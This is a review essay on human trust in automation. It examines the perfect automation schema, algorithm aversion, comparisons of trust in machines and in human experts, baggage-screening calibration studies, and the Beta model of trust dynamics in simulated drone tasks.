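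So the lower trust must have extended to other scenes. The schema would explain this if one apparent mistake made students doubt the robot's later verdicts. Alternatively, students with strong all-or-none beliefs may have trusted it less from the first stop. The instructions told everyone that some of the technology was still in development and asked them to consider how plausible it was that it would work as intended. Someone who thinks an imperfect machine is a broken one might well have less trust in a robot still in development, even before it gives a verdict. An average over 24 scenes can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow trust from trial to trial, as one experiment with drone operators did.

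In *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, Alarcon (2021) looked at change over time. In this work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, people dealt with a human or robot partner that broke their trust, either by performing badly or by seeming to lack goodwill or integrity. The schema predicted differences in how people's view of the partner's benevolence, meaning whether it had their interests at heart, changed after the breach.

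This is further evidence that the schema is related to how people react to failure. It is odd, though, that the effect appeared in judgments of benevolence. The schema is a belief about performance, so it should first affect how able people think the partner is. Perhaps people who expect flawless work take a lapse personally, but nothing in the schema as Dzindolet's team described it suggests this.

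The results for high expectations are harder to reconcile. Higher expectations were associated with more trust among the F-16 pilots and in both simulator studies, but not among Lin and colleagues' students. With 118 students, an observed correlation of −0.07 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.11, a range that includes a weak positive relationship but not a moderate one.

Favourable attitudes to machines may raise trust only in machines that perform well. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) has some evidence for this. In one of its studies, people with a greater propensity to trust machines consistently reported more trust in AI applications only when the applications performed well. High expectations might work the same way, increasing trust in a dependable collision-avoidance system but not in a robot that labels a quiet street dangerous.

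This explanation implies that people with high expectations lose more trust than others when a machine turns out to be doubtful, since they trust a good machine more than others do but a doubtful one no more. The 2015 studies tested for that larger loss and did not find it. Alternatively, the students may have regarded a threat-detecting robot as too unfamiliar for their opinions of ordinary automation to apply, so high expectations did not raise their initial trust in it. Under either explanation, the results for high expectations conflict in a way that those for all-or-none thinking do not.

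### One construct, two, or propensity to trust

Researchers define the schema differently, so two studies could report opposite findings about it and both be right. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* uses the term only for the assumption that machines are perfect, which is closest to high expectations. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* uses it for the whole sequence of assumed perfection and rapid loss of trust. Gibson and colleagues define it as high initial expectations together with low forgiveness after a failure, while the 2015 studies ended by favouring all-or-none thinking alone.

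If high expectations and all-or-none thinking were parts of one belief, people with one should usually have the other. The correlation between them was 0.05 and 0.38 in the two 2015 samples and 0.60 in 2019, after correcting for random error in the scores. Lin and colleagues found 0.22 without that correction. Sampling error might explain some of this spread, but the range is wide for what should be a stable feature of how people think about machines.

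The high correlation from 2019 may be inflated, because some people tend to agree with any statement. Questionnaires usually guard against this with reverse-worded statements, for which agreement counts against the belief. Merritt and her co-authors dropped these from the schema scale in both 2015 and 2019 because they worked poorly. Without them, people who agree readily will score high on both beliefs, which can make the beliefs look more closely related than they are. However, this doesn't explain why the same scale gave a correlation of 0.05 in another sample.

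Gibson and colleagues note that the 2015 paper first suggested that high expectations are really propensity to trust. The 2019 data partly support this. High expectations correlated with propensity to trust at 0.35, while all-or-none thinking correlated with it at −0.04. People who were generally readier to trust machines thus tended to expect better performance from them, but were hardly more or less likely to regard an error as proof that a machine is broken.

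Still, a correlation of 0.35 is far from perfect. Correcting for random error in both questionnaires raises it to about 0.45, which means the two scores share about a fifth of their variation. The average scores also differ greatly. One propensity statement is "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", and plenty of people who agree with it would not say that automated systems can always be counted on. Merritt and colleagues also tested a statistical model in which propensity to trust underlay the other attitudes they measured, including high expectations, but it fitted the answers less well than a model that kept the attitudes separate.

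The evidence therefore favours treating high expectations and all-or-none thinking as separate constructs. High expectations overlap with propensity to trust but are more extreme, and they have predicted trust in a machine in some settings but not others. All-or-none thinking is distinct from propensity to trust and is the more plausible explanation for why some people react so badly to an error, though its effect in the robot experiment was small and depended on the measure of trust.

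The idea of a single schema could also hold if high expectations and all-or-none thinking have no effect separately but make trust collapse when the same person holds both. The two beliefs would not have to be correlated. Suppose that people who hold both lose three points of trust after an error and everyone else loses one, and that equal numbers of people hold both beliefs, neither, only the first, and only the second.

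People with strong all-or-none beliefs would then lose two points on average, and people without them would lose one. The same would be true of people with and without high expectations, so each belief should predict the fall in trust even when researchers analyse it separately. In the 2015 studies, only all-or-none thinking did. Unless those studies were too small to detect an effect of high expectations, people who see any error as a sign of a broken machine lose more trust whether or not they expected the machine to be perfect.

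## Are machines judged more harshly than human experts?

The perfect automation schema predicts that people will initially trust a machine more than a human, then lose more trust in it after a mistake. Testing this requires comparing the machine with a human adviser, because people might lose just as much trust in a colleague who made the same mistake. It also matters who the adviser is. In the soldier experiments, the adviser was a fellow student, not an expert.

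### People who watched an algorithm err

The best support for the prediction comes from research on forecasting. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. The paper defines an algorithm as any formula or rule that turns data into forecasts. They suspected that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and tested this in five studies with almost 2,400 participants.

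In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They read about real past students, including their test scores and interview ratings, and predicted each student's percentile rank in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. For practice, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, and a third made forecasts and saw the model's as well as the results. A fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

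The model was a mediocre forecaster but better than the participants. Among people who saw both, its forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Relying on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than they did.

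The model's advantage was much larger in two online studies, in which participants predicted how American states ranked by number of departing air passengers. Their errors were about twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model at work still made them less willing to use it. The evidence from the smaller study, with 410 people, was fairly weak, and the effect could have been due to chance among those who had seen the model make better predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues had also seen weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

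All these participants were choosing between a machine and themselves, and some people want their own work to count. Another of the studies removed that motive by having 354 participants choose between the model and an anonymous person from the first study. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was about 3.3 among those who hadn't seen its forecasts and 2.9 among those who had. The corresponding figures for the human forecaster were about 3.1 and 2.9, even though the human made larger errors.

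Participants therefore started with more confidence in the model than in the human and lost more of it, as the schema predicts. If people treated an imperfect machine as a broken one, they would have ended up clearly less confident in the model than in the human, but they did not. Still, across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human.

People could also lose more confidence in a model than in a person without believing that machines are perfect. The instructions in the business-school studies described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", while nobody vouched for the other participant. People who then saw the model miss by 23 percentiles had more reason to revise their opinion of it than of the other participant. This kind of ordinary learning is a weaker explanation for why people bet on a forecaster they had just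 seen do worse. Still, the human in these studies was always an amateur, either the participant or someone like them.

### An experienced colleague as the alternative

Psychologists in Berlin compared machines with an expert in three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021. Participants received advice on ten cases and made the final decisions themselves. In one experiment, they assessed loan applications. In the other two, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray might show malignant tissue, or how much of the material in a chemical plant container might be reactive.

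The adviser was an AI built on neural networks, a conventional decision-support system with a fixed algorithm, or a colleague with long experience. The researchers told everyone that their adviser was right more than 90% of the time. For half the participants, the adviser was right in all ten cases. For the other half, the adviser made one glaring error in the seventh case, such as recommending a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts, or putting the suspicious part of an X-ray at 8% when the true figure was 59%. After the last case, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100.

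| Task | Participants | Trust in the colleague | Trust in the AI | Trust in the fixed system | Variation in trust explained by type of adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 4.7% |
| X-rays | 268 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 | 11.7% |
| Chemical plant | 274 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 6.3% |

People trusted the colleague more than the machines every time, even in the two tasks that consisted of measuring an image, which computers do well. The error affected trust less than the type of adviser did. In the loan task, it lowered average trust from 81.5 to 77.7, a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the X-ray task, the fall was significant, but the error explained only 2.5% of the variation in trust. The researchers found no sign that people forgave the colleague more readily than the machines.

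However, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference in forgiveness. Each combination of adviser and error had at most 50 participants, and the published statistics imply a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 22 points in the trust ratings. The difference between the trust lost in the AI and in the colleague would then have a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points, which is larger than the total loss of trust in the loan task.

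The researchers also could not tell whether 77 participants who had copied the wrong recommendation exactly were inattentive or over-trusting, so they removed them. If the over-trusting ones mostly had a machine as their adviser, removing them would have made the machines look less trusted than they were. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the ratings measure trust after ten cases, which may differ from initial trust.

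The colleague's higher trust ratings did not always affect what people did. In the loan experiment, participants considered the three advisers about equally reliable and followed their recommendations about equally closely. But they thought the colleague took more responsibility for the advice, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the AI and 3.4 for the fixed system. Perhaps they gave the colleague a higher trust rating partly because a person can be held responsible for a bad loan.

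Participants' preference reversed in favor of the machines when the researchers asked how willing they would be to have each kind of adviser assess them, for example as loan applicants. On a seven-point scale, willingness averaged 3.9 for the fixed system, 3.7 for the AI and 2.8 for the human, so participants did not dislike machines in general.

### The expert, the AI and the novice

If people trusted the colleague more because of their expertise, they should still trust a machine more than a beginner. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this online with a simulated X-ray task. They told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Every participant received perfect support, then support with errors, then perfect support again, so the researchers could track how each person's trust changed.

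Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and ranked the three in the same order for reliability. Their trust and reliance fell when the advisers made errors and recovered when the advice became perfect again. They did not forgive any adviser more than the others.

The ranking helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about initial trust. Participants initially trusted the contrast detector in the soldier experiments and the model in the business-school studies more than the amateurs they were compared with, but participants in Berlin trusted the machines less than an expert. The ranking doesn't explain why studies disagreed about how errors affect trust. Dietvorst's team found that people lost more confidence in a model than in an amateur, so the AI should have lost more trust than the novice, but it did not. However, the novice in the X-ray task had given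 a run of perfect advice just before the errors began, which the amateur forecasters never did, so participants may have had unusually high expectations of that novice.

In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues use the title term for a pattern in which people trust AI less than human experts throughout, but lose and regain trust in both in the same way. The term reverses the perfect automation schema, since people expect less of a machine than of an expert and react to its errors as they would to the expert's.

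"Schema" may be too strong a word for the imperfect automation schema, which describes differences between group averages, whereas the original schema is a belief that individuals can hold. The expert's lead could come from respect for experts as much as from any belief about machines.

A similar pattern appeared in decisions about hiring and bonuses. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, in which people trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones. Some participants saw a mostly male shortlist, which suggested bias, and their reaction did not depend on whether the support came from a human, a machine or both. This extends the finding of equal forgiveness to lapses in fairness.

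People don't always favor human experts over machines. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which patients trusted human physicians much more than AI, even when they knew that a human was more likely to make a biased error. But physicians may see it differently. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) reports an experiment in which doctors received correct advice on X-rays and were told that it came from either an AI or a human radiologist. The doctors rated the AI's advice more highly, according to *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Since all of the advice was correct, the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to an error.

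People can also prefer a machine when they know it is no more accurate than the human. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants had to hand a prediction task to either an algorithm or another person. They were told that the two were equally accurate, and they chose the algorithm in 66% of cases.

### Advice about money

Financial advice offers another comparison between machines and experts, and two recent papers disagree about which starts ahead. Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, had 157 people forecast a stock price over 30 rounds. In each round, participants made a forecast, saw advice from an "AI system" or a "human expert", and then made a final forecast. The advice was the same under either label. Kim and Park measured reliance by how far people moved towards it:

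weight of advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (advice − initial forecast)

Someone who first predicts 20, sees advice of 30 and settles on 24 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means copying it.

Before the task, participants reported similarly low trust in AI and human experts, with averages from 2.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. In the 17th round, the price jumped. For some participants the jump was a single outlier, and they kept giving the advice about the same weight. For others the price stayed at a new level, and the weight they gave the advice fell from 0.46 to 0.40 for the AI and from 0.48 to 0.32 for the human expert.

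Kim and Park's test does not establish their conclusion that people lost significantly more trust in the human expert than in the AI, which would be the opposite of what the original schema predicts. They report a difference of 0.151 between the two falls in trust, but that figure is the fall for the human expert alone, because their statistical model has no term for the change that both groups went through after the jump. The actual gap is about 0.086. With only 36 people in one group and 45 in the other, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.13, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The results do make it unlikely that trust in the AI fell much more than trust in the human expert.

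Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, found that people initially trusted an AI adviser more than human experts. In their first experiment, 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds read a recommendation from either an AI adviser or certified experts with at least ten years' experience. Average trust was 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. The type of adviser explained only about 4% of the variation in trust, but the result goes against the imperfect automation schema because the humans were experts.

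In the second experiment, 294 people received advice from an AI or human adviser over three rounds. For about two-thirds of them, the second-round recommendation lost money, and their trust dropped sharply compared with the group whose adviser was right every time. The drop was not significantly larger for the AI than for the human adviser, and the difference explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. Han and Ko nevertheless describe trust in AI as especially sensitive to errors and distinct from trust between people.

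The drop was also brief. By the third round, people who had seen the error and received no explanation rated their trust at 4.73, compared with 4.55 at the start. Someone with strong all-or-none beliefs should have taken longer to regain trust in the machine.

### Can a defender save the original idea?

The perfect automation schema may have been accurate around 2000, when the soldier experiments took place, and become less so as people saw computers fail over the next two decades. But experience with chatbots cannot explain why machines came second in the Berlin experiments, which predate the release of ChatGPT. Han and Ko found AI ahead of experts in data collected in July 2025, after years of public experience with AI mistakes. These experiments differed in task and country as well as date, so they can't show a trend. If the schema does change with the technology, it is less useful as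 an explanation, because researchers would have to measure it again for each generation of machines.

People might instead put modern AI in a different category. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (2023) notes that most of the studies that found harsher reactions to machines used systems with fixed rules. Users may expect a fixed rule to repeat its mistake, but they might forgive a system that learns, much as they would forgive a person. But the Berlin experiments included both kinds of machine and found almost no difference in trust between them. People may also doubt that AI can learn from its mistakes the way humans do. Two of the studies in the 2025 healthcare review found this doubt among patients.

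A better defence of the perfect automation schema appeals to the choice of comparison person. The 2023 experiment confirms that people trust a machine more than a novice, so the claim about high initial trust holds if it is limited to comparisons of that kind. The claim about a larger loss of trust does not hold even then, because participants forgave the AI and the novice equally.

The Berlin researchers told participants that every adviser was more than 90% reliable, and the students in the soldier experiments had also heard that their aid was not perfect. A defender could also argue that the Berlin announcement weakened the schema, because people who expect a machine to be wrong sometimes have less reason to be shocked when it is, but the same objection would apply to the original evidence.

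A minority of people may judge machines more harshly, since those high in all-or-none thinking might react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's. The Berlin researchers measured participants' general readiness to trust technology, but not their belief in the schema, so their results don't rule this out.

Finally, participants in most of these experiments had nothing to lose. The Berlin researchers paid everyone £1.40 whatever they decided, and Han and Ko's investors dealt with imaginary money. People may be more forgiving of a machine when its mistake costs them nothing. Dietvorst's team tied real bonuses to the choice of forecaster and found a harsher reaction to the machine, but their human forecasters were amateurs, so either feature could explain the result. Kim and Park come closest to separating the two. They presented their human adviser as an expert and paid participants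 an average of $1.25 on top of a $2 fee, and the AI did not lose more trust than the human. That is still a small stake, and someone with their savings in a fund might be less forgiving of a machine.

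## Simulated baggage screening: who adjusts trust when reliability changes

A large loss of trust after an aid makes an error can be an overreaction, as the perfect automation schema implies, or a correct response to an aid that has become less reliable. Researchers who measure only the size of the loss can't tell which it is. They also need to vary the aid's reliability and see whose trust changes with it.

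In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso used a simulated airport security task. Their 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with help from an automated aid whose reliability varied. The researchers measured each participant's expectancy, meaning how trustworthy they expected automation to be. They also asked participants how much they trusted the aid and how reliable they thought it was.

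### A stronger response in both directions

Participants with high expectancy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it got worse or improved. In Lee and See's terms, these participants' trust had better resolution. This supports Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people might adjust better to machines, as they seem to do with other people.

Pop's 2013 thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, had reported the same pattern among 176 participants, who also searched 200 images. The thesis and the article may share some participants, so their findings may not be independent.

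The response to improved reliability is more informative than the response to a decline. When reliability declines, trusting people's trust may fall further only because it starts higher. But a higher start leaves less room for trust to rise when reliability improves, unless the improvement comes after a decline.

The schema does not predict this half of the result. Someone who thinks that a machine that errs is broken has little reason to treat a run of correct answers as a repair, so the schema suggests that trust should fall steeply and recover slowly. But the trusting participants also responded strongly when reliability improved.

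Expecting automation to be trustworthy is a milder belief than expecting it to be nearly perfect, and is closer to propensity to trust. This difference may explain why Pop's participants who expected automation to be trustworthy reacted more when its reliability declined, while Merritt and colleagues (2015) found no link between high expectations and loss of trust.

### Blaming the bag or the program

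Psychologists call a person's explanation of why something happened an attribution. Suppose the aid clears a bag that contains a knife. One screener may conclude that the aid is bad at finding knives, while another may blame the cables that hid the blade. Pop's thesis explains high-expectancy participants' greater sensitivity to changes in reliability by their habit of blaming errors on the situation rather than on the automation.

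This seems backwards, because someone who blames the bag excuses the program and should lose less trust in it. Pop and colleagues argue that blaming outside factors helps people understand which tasks and situations make an aid more or less reliable. A screener who has learned that the aid struggles with cluttered bags will trust it less during a run of them and more when the bags are tidy again. Someone who simply thought the program was poor would have no reason to expect better results with a tidy bag. Blaming the situation can thus give trust what Lee and See call specificity.

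However, this works only if reliability varies with something people can see. If an experimenter adds more errors to one set of images at random, a screener who blames clutter has learned a false rule. The screener's trust might still follow reliability, because people who blame a passing circumstance may keep watching to see whether the aid improves, while people who have made up their minds about the program may stop paying attention to the evidence.

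Blaming the situation can also be a mistake. A screener who blames the bag's contents every time the aid misses a knife will continue to trust an aid that misses knives of all kinds. Screeners do better when they identify the right cause, which is sometimes the aid itself.

When Pop and colleagues manipulated what participants believed caused the aid's errors, the difference between people with high and low expectancy disappeared. This is better evidence than a correlation between attributions and sensitivity, because people who trust machines may differ from others in many ways, such as their experience with computers, and the manipulation changed their explanations without changing these.

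A difference between two groups can disappear because either group changes. The sceptical participants may have become more responsive to reliability, or the trusting ones less so. Only the first change would be useful to a designer, and Pop and colleagues seem to have it in mind when they conclude that attributing errors to external factors "may lead to more appropriate trust". An explanation can also raise trust indiscriminately, as happened in the soldier experiments.

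### Does a larger change mean a better match?

Pop and colleagues asked whether trusting people are better at calibrating their trust, but the result they report concerns sensitivity. A person's trust can respond to changes in an aid's reliability and still be too high or too low. Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and three people estimate its reliability before and after the change.

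| Person | Estimate when the aid is 90% reliable | Estimate when it is 70% reliable | Change | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely adjusts | 80% | 78% | −2 points | 9 points |
| Adjusts by the right amount | 95% | 75% | −20 points | 5 points |
| Overreacts | 95% | 45% | −50 points | 15 points |

The person who overreacts is the most sensitive of the three but has the least accurate estimates. So if one group is more sensitive than another, its estimates may be either more or less accurate. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by evaluating sensitivity and calibration separately.

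Researchers can test calibration by asking people how reliable an aid is, because these estimates, unlike trust ratings, can be on the same scale as the aid's actual reliability. To show that trusting people are better calibrated, researchers would need to find that their estimates are closer to the actual reliability after each change, not only that their estimates changed more.

The ambiguity also affects the evidence for the schema. The person in the second row had a more accurate estimate than the person in the first, both before and after the decline, but lowered it ten times as much. A researcher who saw only the changes might conclude that high expectations had made the second person overreact.

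Pop's result therefore gives reason to doubt that a large fall in trust means poor calibration, though it doesn't show that high expectations produce well-calibrated trust. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues found a link between all-or-none thinking and a larger fall in trust. People who think that a machine that errs is broken may well overreact, but researchers can't tell this from the size of the fall unless they also know how far trust should have fallen.

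### Trust that does not follow reliability

Average trust does not always follow reliability. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) compared people whose aid became more reliable with people whose aid became less reliable. Based on earlier results, the researchers expected trust to decline in both groups.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which participants received immediate feedback on their performance. The aid's initial reliability affected how much they trusted it, but trust then declined in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. Participants' performance, however, rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

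One possible reason is that a bad start hinders the growth of trust, as the 2024 paper suggests. Someone who has watched an aid fail half the time may need to see it perform well for a long time before trusting it. Given Pop's result, this may depend on the person. If trust in an improving aid rises among people who expect automation to be trustworthy but keeps falling among everyone else, average trust could stay flat or fall.

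People might also change how much they depend on an aid as its reliability changes without reporting any change in trust, as the 2024 paper suggests. The performance figures from the 2025 experiment can't show whether this happened, because a better aid improves results even for people who follow it no more often than before. Pop's trusting and sceptical participants differed in how they rated the aid. The sceptics might have changed how closely they followed its advice while giving it much the same rating throughout.

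### How long a first impression lasts

A person's general attitude to machines should matter most before they have used a particular one. *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008) contrasts this dispositional trust with history-based trust, which develops through using a machine. *Trusting Robocop* (2019) cites earlier research linking dispositional trust and extraversion to trust in automation, particularly early on.

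*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) examined this change in a baggage-screening experiment with 253 students. Merritt and Ilgen also used an X-ray screening task with a sample of nearly the same size, and the two works may share some data.

Students in Drzakowski's experiment had 20 minutes to screen as many bags as they could, and about 30% of the bags contained a gun or knife. They earned 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They earned 25 points for clearing a harmless bag and lost 25 for searching one. The top scorer in each condition won $50, so the students had more at stake than in many experiments of this kind.

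Some students had an aid that was right 85% of the time, and others had one that was right 65% of the time and often gave no answer. Drzakowski told them these figures and showed them a one-minute demonstration before asking how much they trusted the aid. After each bag, the students learned whether their own decision had been correct, so they could work out whether the aid had been right too.

To measure propensity to trust machines, Drzakowski used an older questionnaire with statements about things like cash machines and computerised library searches. Scores correlated with trust at 0.23 before the task and close to zero afterwards (Drzakowski gives −0.02 in the text and 0.07 in a table). Drzakowski concluded that people bring preconceptions about automation to a new machine but drop them once they have used it.

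The questionnaire had poor internal consistency (alpha = 0.65), but this can't explain the change, because random error in the scores would have weakened both correlations. A more serious problem is that Drzakowski measured trust with six statements before the task and a different set of 36 afterwards. The later statements were more specific, for example about whether the aid would break down, and a general attitude to machines may have less influence on how people respond to them.

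Half the students could choose whether to switch the aid on, and the published averages imply that they did so for only about 16% of bags. The other half saw the aid's verdict on every bag. Trust before the task correlated with trust afterward at 0.52 among students who had the choice and at 0.35 among the others. First impressions therefore seem to have lasted better among students who saw less of the aid, which fits the idea that experience replaces them, although a gap this size could be due to chance.

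But first impressions can fade without trust becoming more accurate. A near-zero correlation shows that the students' final trust no longer depended on their general attitude to machines, but the correlation would also be near zero if they had all come to distrust a good aid. The evidence about initial trust is also unclear. In one of Drzakowski's tables, average trust is higher for the worse aid (3.08 out of 5) than for the better one (2.73). The labels may be swapped, since Drzakowski treats the attempt to create high and low trust as a success.

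Other studies have found that disposition has a more lasting effect. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people worked with an aid for 40 trials. After accounting for the aid's reliability, those with a higher propensity to trust still trusted it more at the end. *More Than a Feeling* (2021), on trust in service robots, also cites research linking propensity to trust with trust in a particular system before and after people use it.

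These results may conflict less than they appear to, because disposition can affect trust in two ways. A simple model is:

trust = *a* + *b* × reliability + *c* × expectancy + *d* × reliability × expectancy

Here reliability and expectancy are measured from their averages. The number *c* is how much more a trusting person trusts an average aid, and *d* is how much more strongly that person's trust responds to reliability. Pop's finding is about *d*. Drzakowski's correlations combine students who had the better aid with students who had the worse one, so they mainly reflect *c*. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also estimates an overall effect of propensity and has no term for *d*.

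Suppose that after the task, trusting students rate the 85% reliable aid half a point higher than sceptical students do, and the 65% reliable aid half a point lower. If each aid has the same number of users, the differences cancel out and the overall correlation between disposition and trust is zero, even though disposition affects how every student judges the aid they used. Drzakowski's result is therefore compatible with Pop's. A general attitude to machines may still influence how people interpret their experience after it stops predicting how much they trust machines on average.

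### What a change in reliability means for a screener

Overall reliability can also be a poor guide to how much trust should change. Suppose that each of Drzakowski's two aids was as accurate on bags with weapons as on bags without them. If 30% of bags contained weapons, 71% of the better aid's alerts would be correct, compared with 44% of the worse aid's. Their all-clears would be correct 93% and 81% of the time, respectively. A 20-point fall in reliability should therefore lower trust in an alert by about 27 points and trust in an all-clear by only 12. Someone whose trust matched the better aid's accuracy, and who then lowered both kinds of trust by 20 points, would trust the worse aid's alerts too much and its all-clears too little.

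Professional screeners seem to take account of how often an alert is right. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport security screeners on a simulated X-ray task with an aid that detected explosives. They varied the aid's accuracy, how well it could tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the share of its alerts that were correct. Screeners' compliance with the aid depended on the share of correct alerts. The aid helped only a little when screeners performed well without it, but it helped a lot when they found the task harder and the aid was good at telling the bags apart. Screeners were also less confident when they performed worse unaided, so they had some sense of when they needed help.

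## Drone operators whose trust was recorded after every trial

In their robot experiment, Lin and colleagues averaged each student's trust over 24 scenes, so they could not tell whether distrustful students had started that way or had lost trust after an apparent mistake. Chung and Yang avoided this problem in *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics* by asking 130 people to rate their trust in an automated threat detector after each of 100 trials.

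### A detector that was often wrong

Each trial lasted ten seconds. Participants used a joystick to keep a swarm of simulated drones level while they looked for a person in four photographs from the drones. The two tasks were on separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. At the start of each trial the detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". Participants could accept this or switch displays and check the photographs. Good performance earned a bonus of $2.50 to $10 on top of a $20 payment. After each trial participants rated their trust by moving a slider, which gave a number from 0 (none at all) to 1 (absolute trust).

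Chung and Yang randomly assigned people to detectors that were 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% reliable, all at or below the rough threshold for a useful aid. All five detectors caught 80% of the threats and raised a false alarm on 40% of the trials without one, so their reliability differed only because the number of threats differed.

| Reliability | Threats in 100 trials | "Danger" alerts that were correct | "Clear" messages that were correct | Accuracy of never reporting a threat |
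|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 18% | 96% | 90% |
| 66% | 30 | 46% | 88% | 70% |
| 70% | 50 | 67% | 75% | 50% |

A participant with the 62% reliable detector could have been right in 90 of 100 trials by ignoring it and never reporting a threat. Very low trust in its alerts and very high trust in its all-clears would both have been justified. A single slider cannot record both, so it is hard to say what rating a well-calibrated person should have given.

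### The Beta model

To describe how each person's trust changed, Chung and Yang used a model from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. In this model, trust depends on two running totals, α for good experience with machines and β for bad:

trust = α / (α + β)

Everyone starts with some amount of each. A success by the aid adds a fixed weight *s* to α, and a failure adds a fixed weight *f* to β. (The model takes its name from the beta distribution, which describes the range of ratings a person might give. The fraction above is the average of that range.)

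Suppose someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and that *s* is 1 and *f* is 2. Their trust starts at 0.60. If the aid succeeds on the first trial, their trust rises to 7/11, or 0.64. If it fails, their trust drops to 6/12, or 0.50. Another person who starts with α = 60 and β = 40 also has a trust of 0.60, because the ratio of the starting totals is the same. But these totals are larger, so a first success would raise this person's trust only to 0.604 and a first failure would lower it only to 0.588.

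Even a stubborn first impression eventually gives way. Guo and Yang show that if an aid has a constant reliability *r*, trust approaches a level that does not depend on the starting totals at all:

long-run trust = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

If successes and failures count equally, this is *r*, so trust ends up matching reliability. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in an aid that is 70% reliable settles at 0.54.

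Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with simulated drones for 100 trials. It predicted their trust ratings with a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The comparison was slightly unfair to the older models because Guo and Yang left out data they normally also use on the person's behaviour, such as how often the person intervenes. They did this so that all three models would rely on the aid's record.

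### Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators

Chung and Yang fitted the model to each participant and summarised each person with two numbers: the average logarithm of their trust ratings, and how far the ratings were from the model's predictions. An algorithm grouped people with similar numbers, separately for each level of reliability, and produced three types.

The 91 Bayesian decision makers had fairly high trust that changed smoothly, much as the model predicted. Bayes's rule is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, but the label means only that the model fitted these people, not that their trust was correct. The 25 disbelievers had low trust throughout and were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the photographs. The ratings of the 14 oscillators swung too widely for the model to fit.

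Guo and Yang had found the same three types among their 39 participants, four of whom almost always reported very low trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found them again in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, in which 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. All three studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Michigan and sorted people by the same two numbers, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

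Using the published average parameters for each group, the model predicts that over 70 successes and 30 failures, trust rises from about 0.64 to 0.68 in the Bayesian group and falls from about 0.18 to 0.16 among the disbelievers. The gap between the groups is 0.46 before the first trial and 0.52 after the last, so starting belief accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the final gap.

The weights given to successes and failures explain why the gap did not close. The disbelievers' trust fell from 0.18 to 0.16 even though the aid was right 70 times out of 100, so they must have given a failure at least 12 times as much weight as a success. The Bayesian group gave a failure at most about 1.1 times as much weight. If the disbelievers had weighed the evidence as the Bayesian group did, their trust would have risen.

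For example, if one person starts with totals of 90 and 10 and another with 1 and 9, their trust is 0.90 and 0.10, which averages 0.50. But their average totals are 45.5 and 9.5, which give a trust of 0.83. This example is hypothetical and may not describe anyone in either group. The heavy weight on failures might also be an artefact. If a person puts the slider near the bottom and leaves it there, the model can fit this only with enormous starting totals or by counting failures far more than successes.

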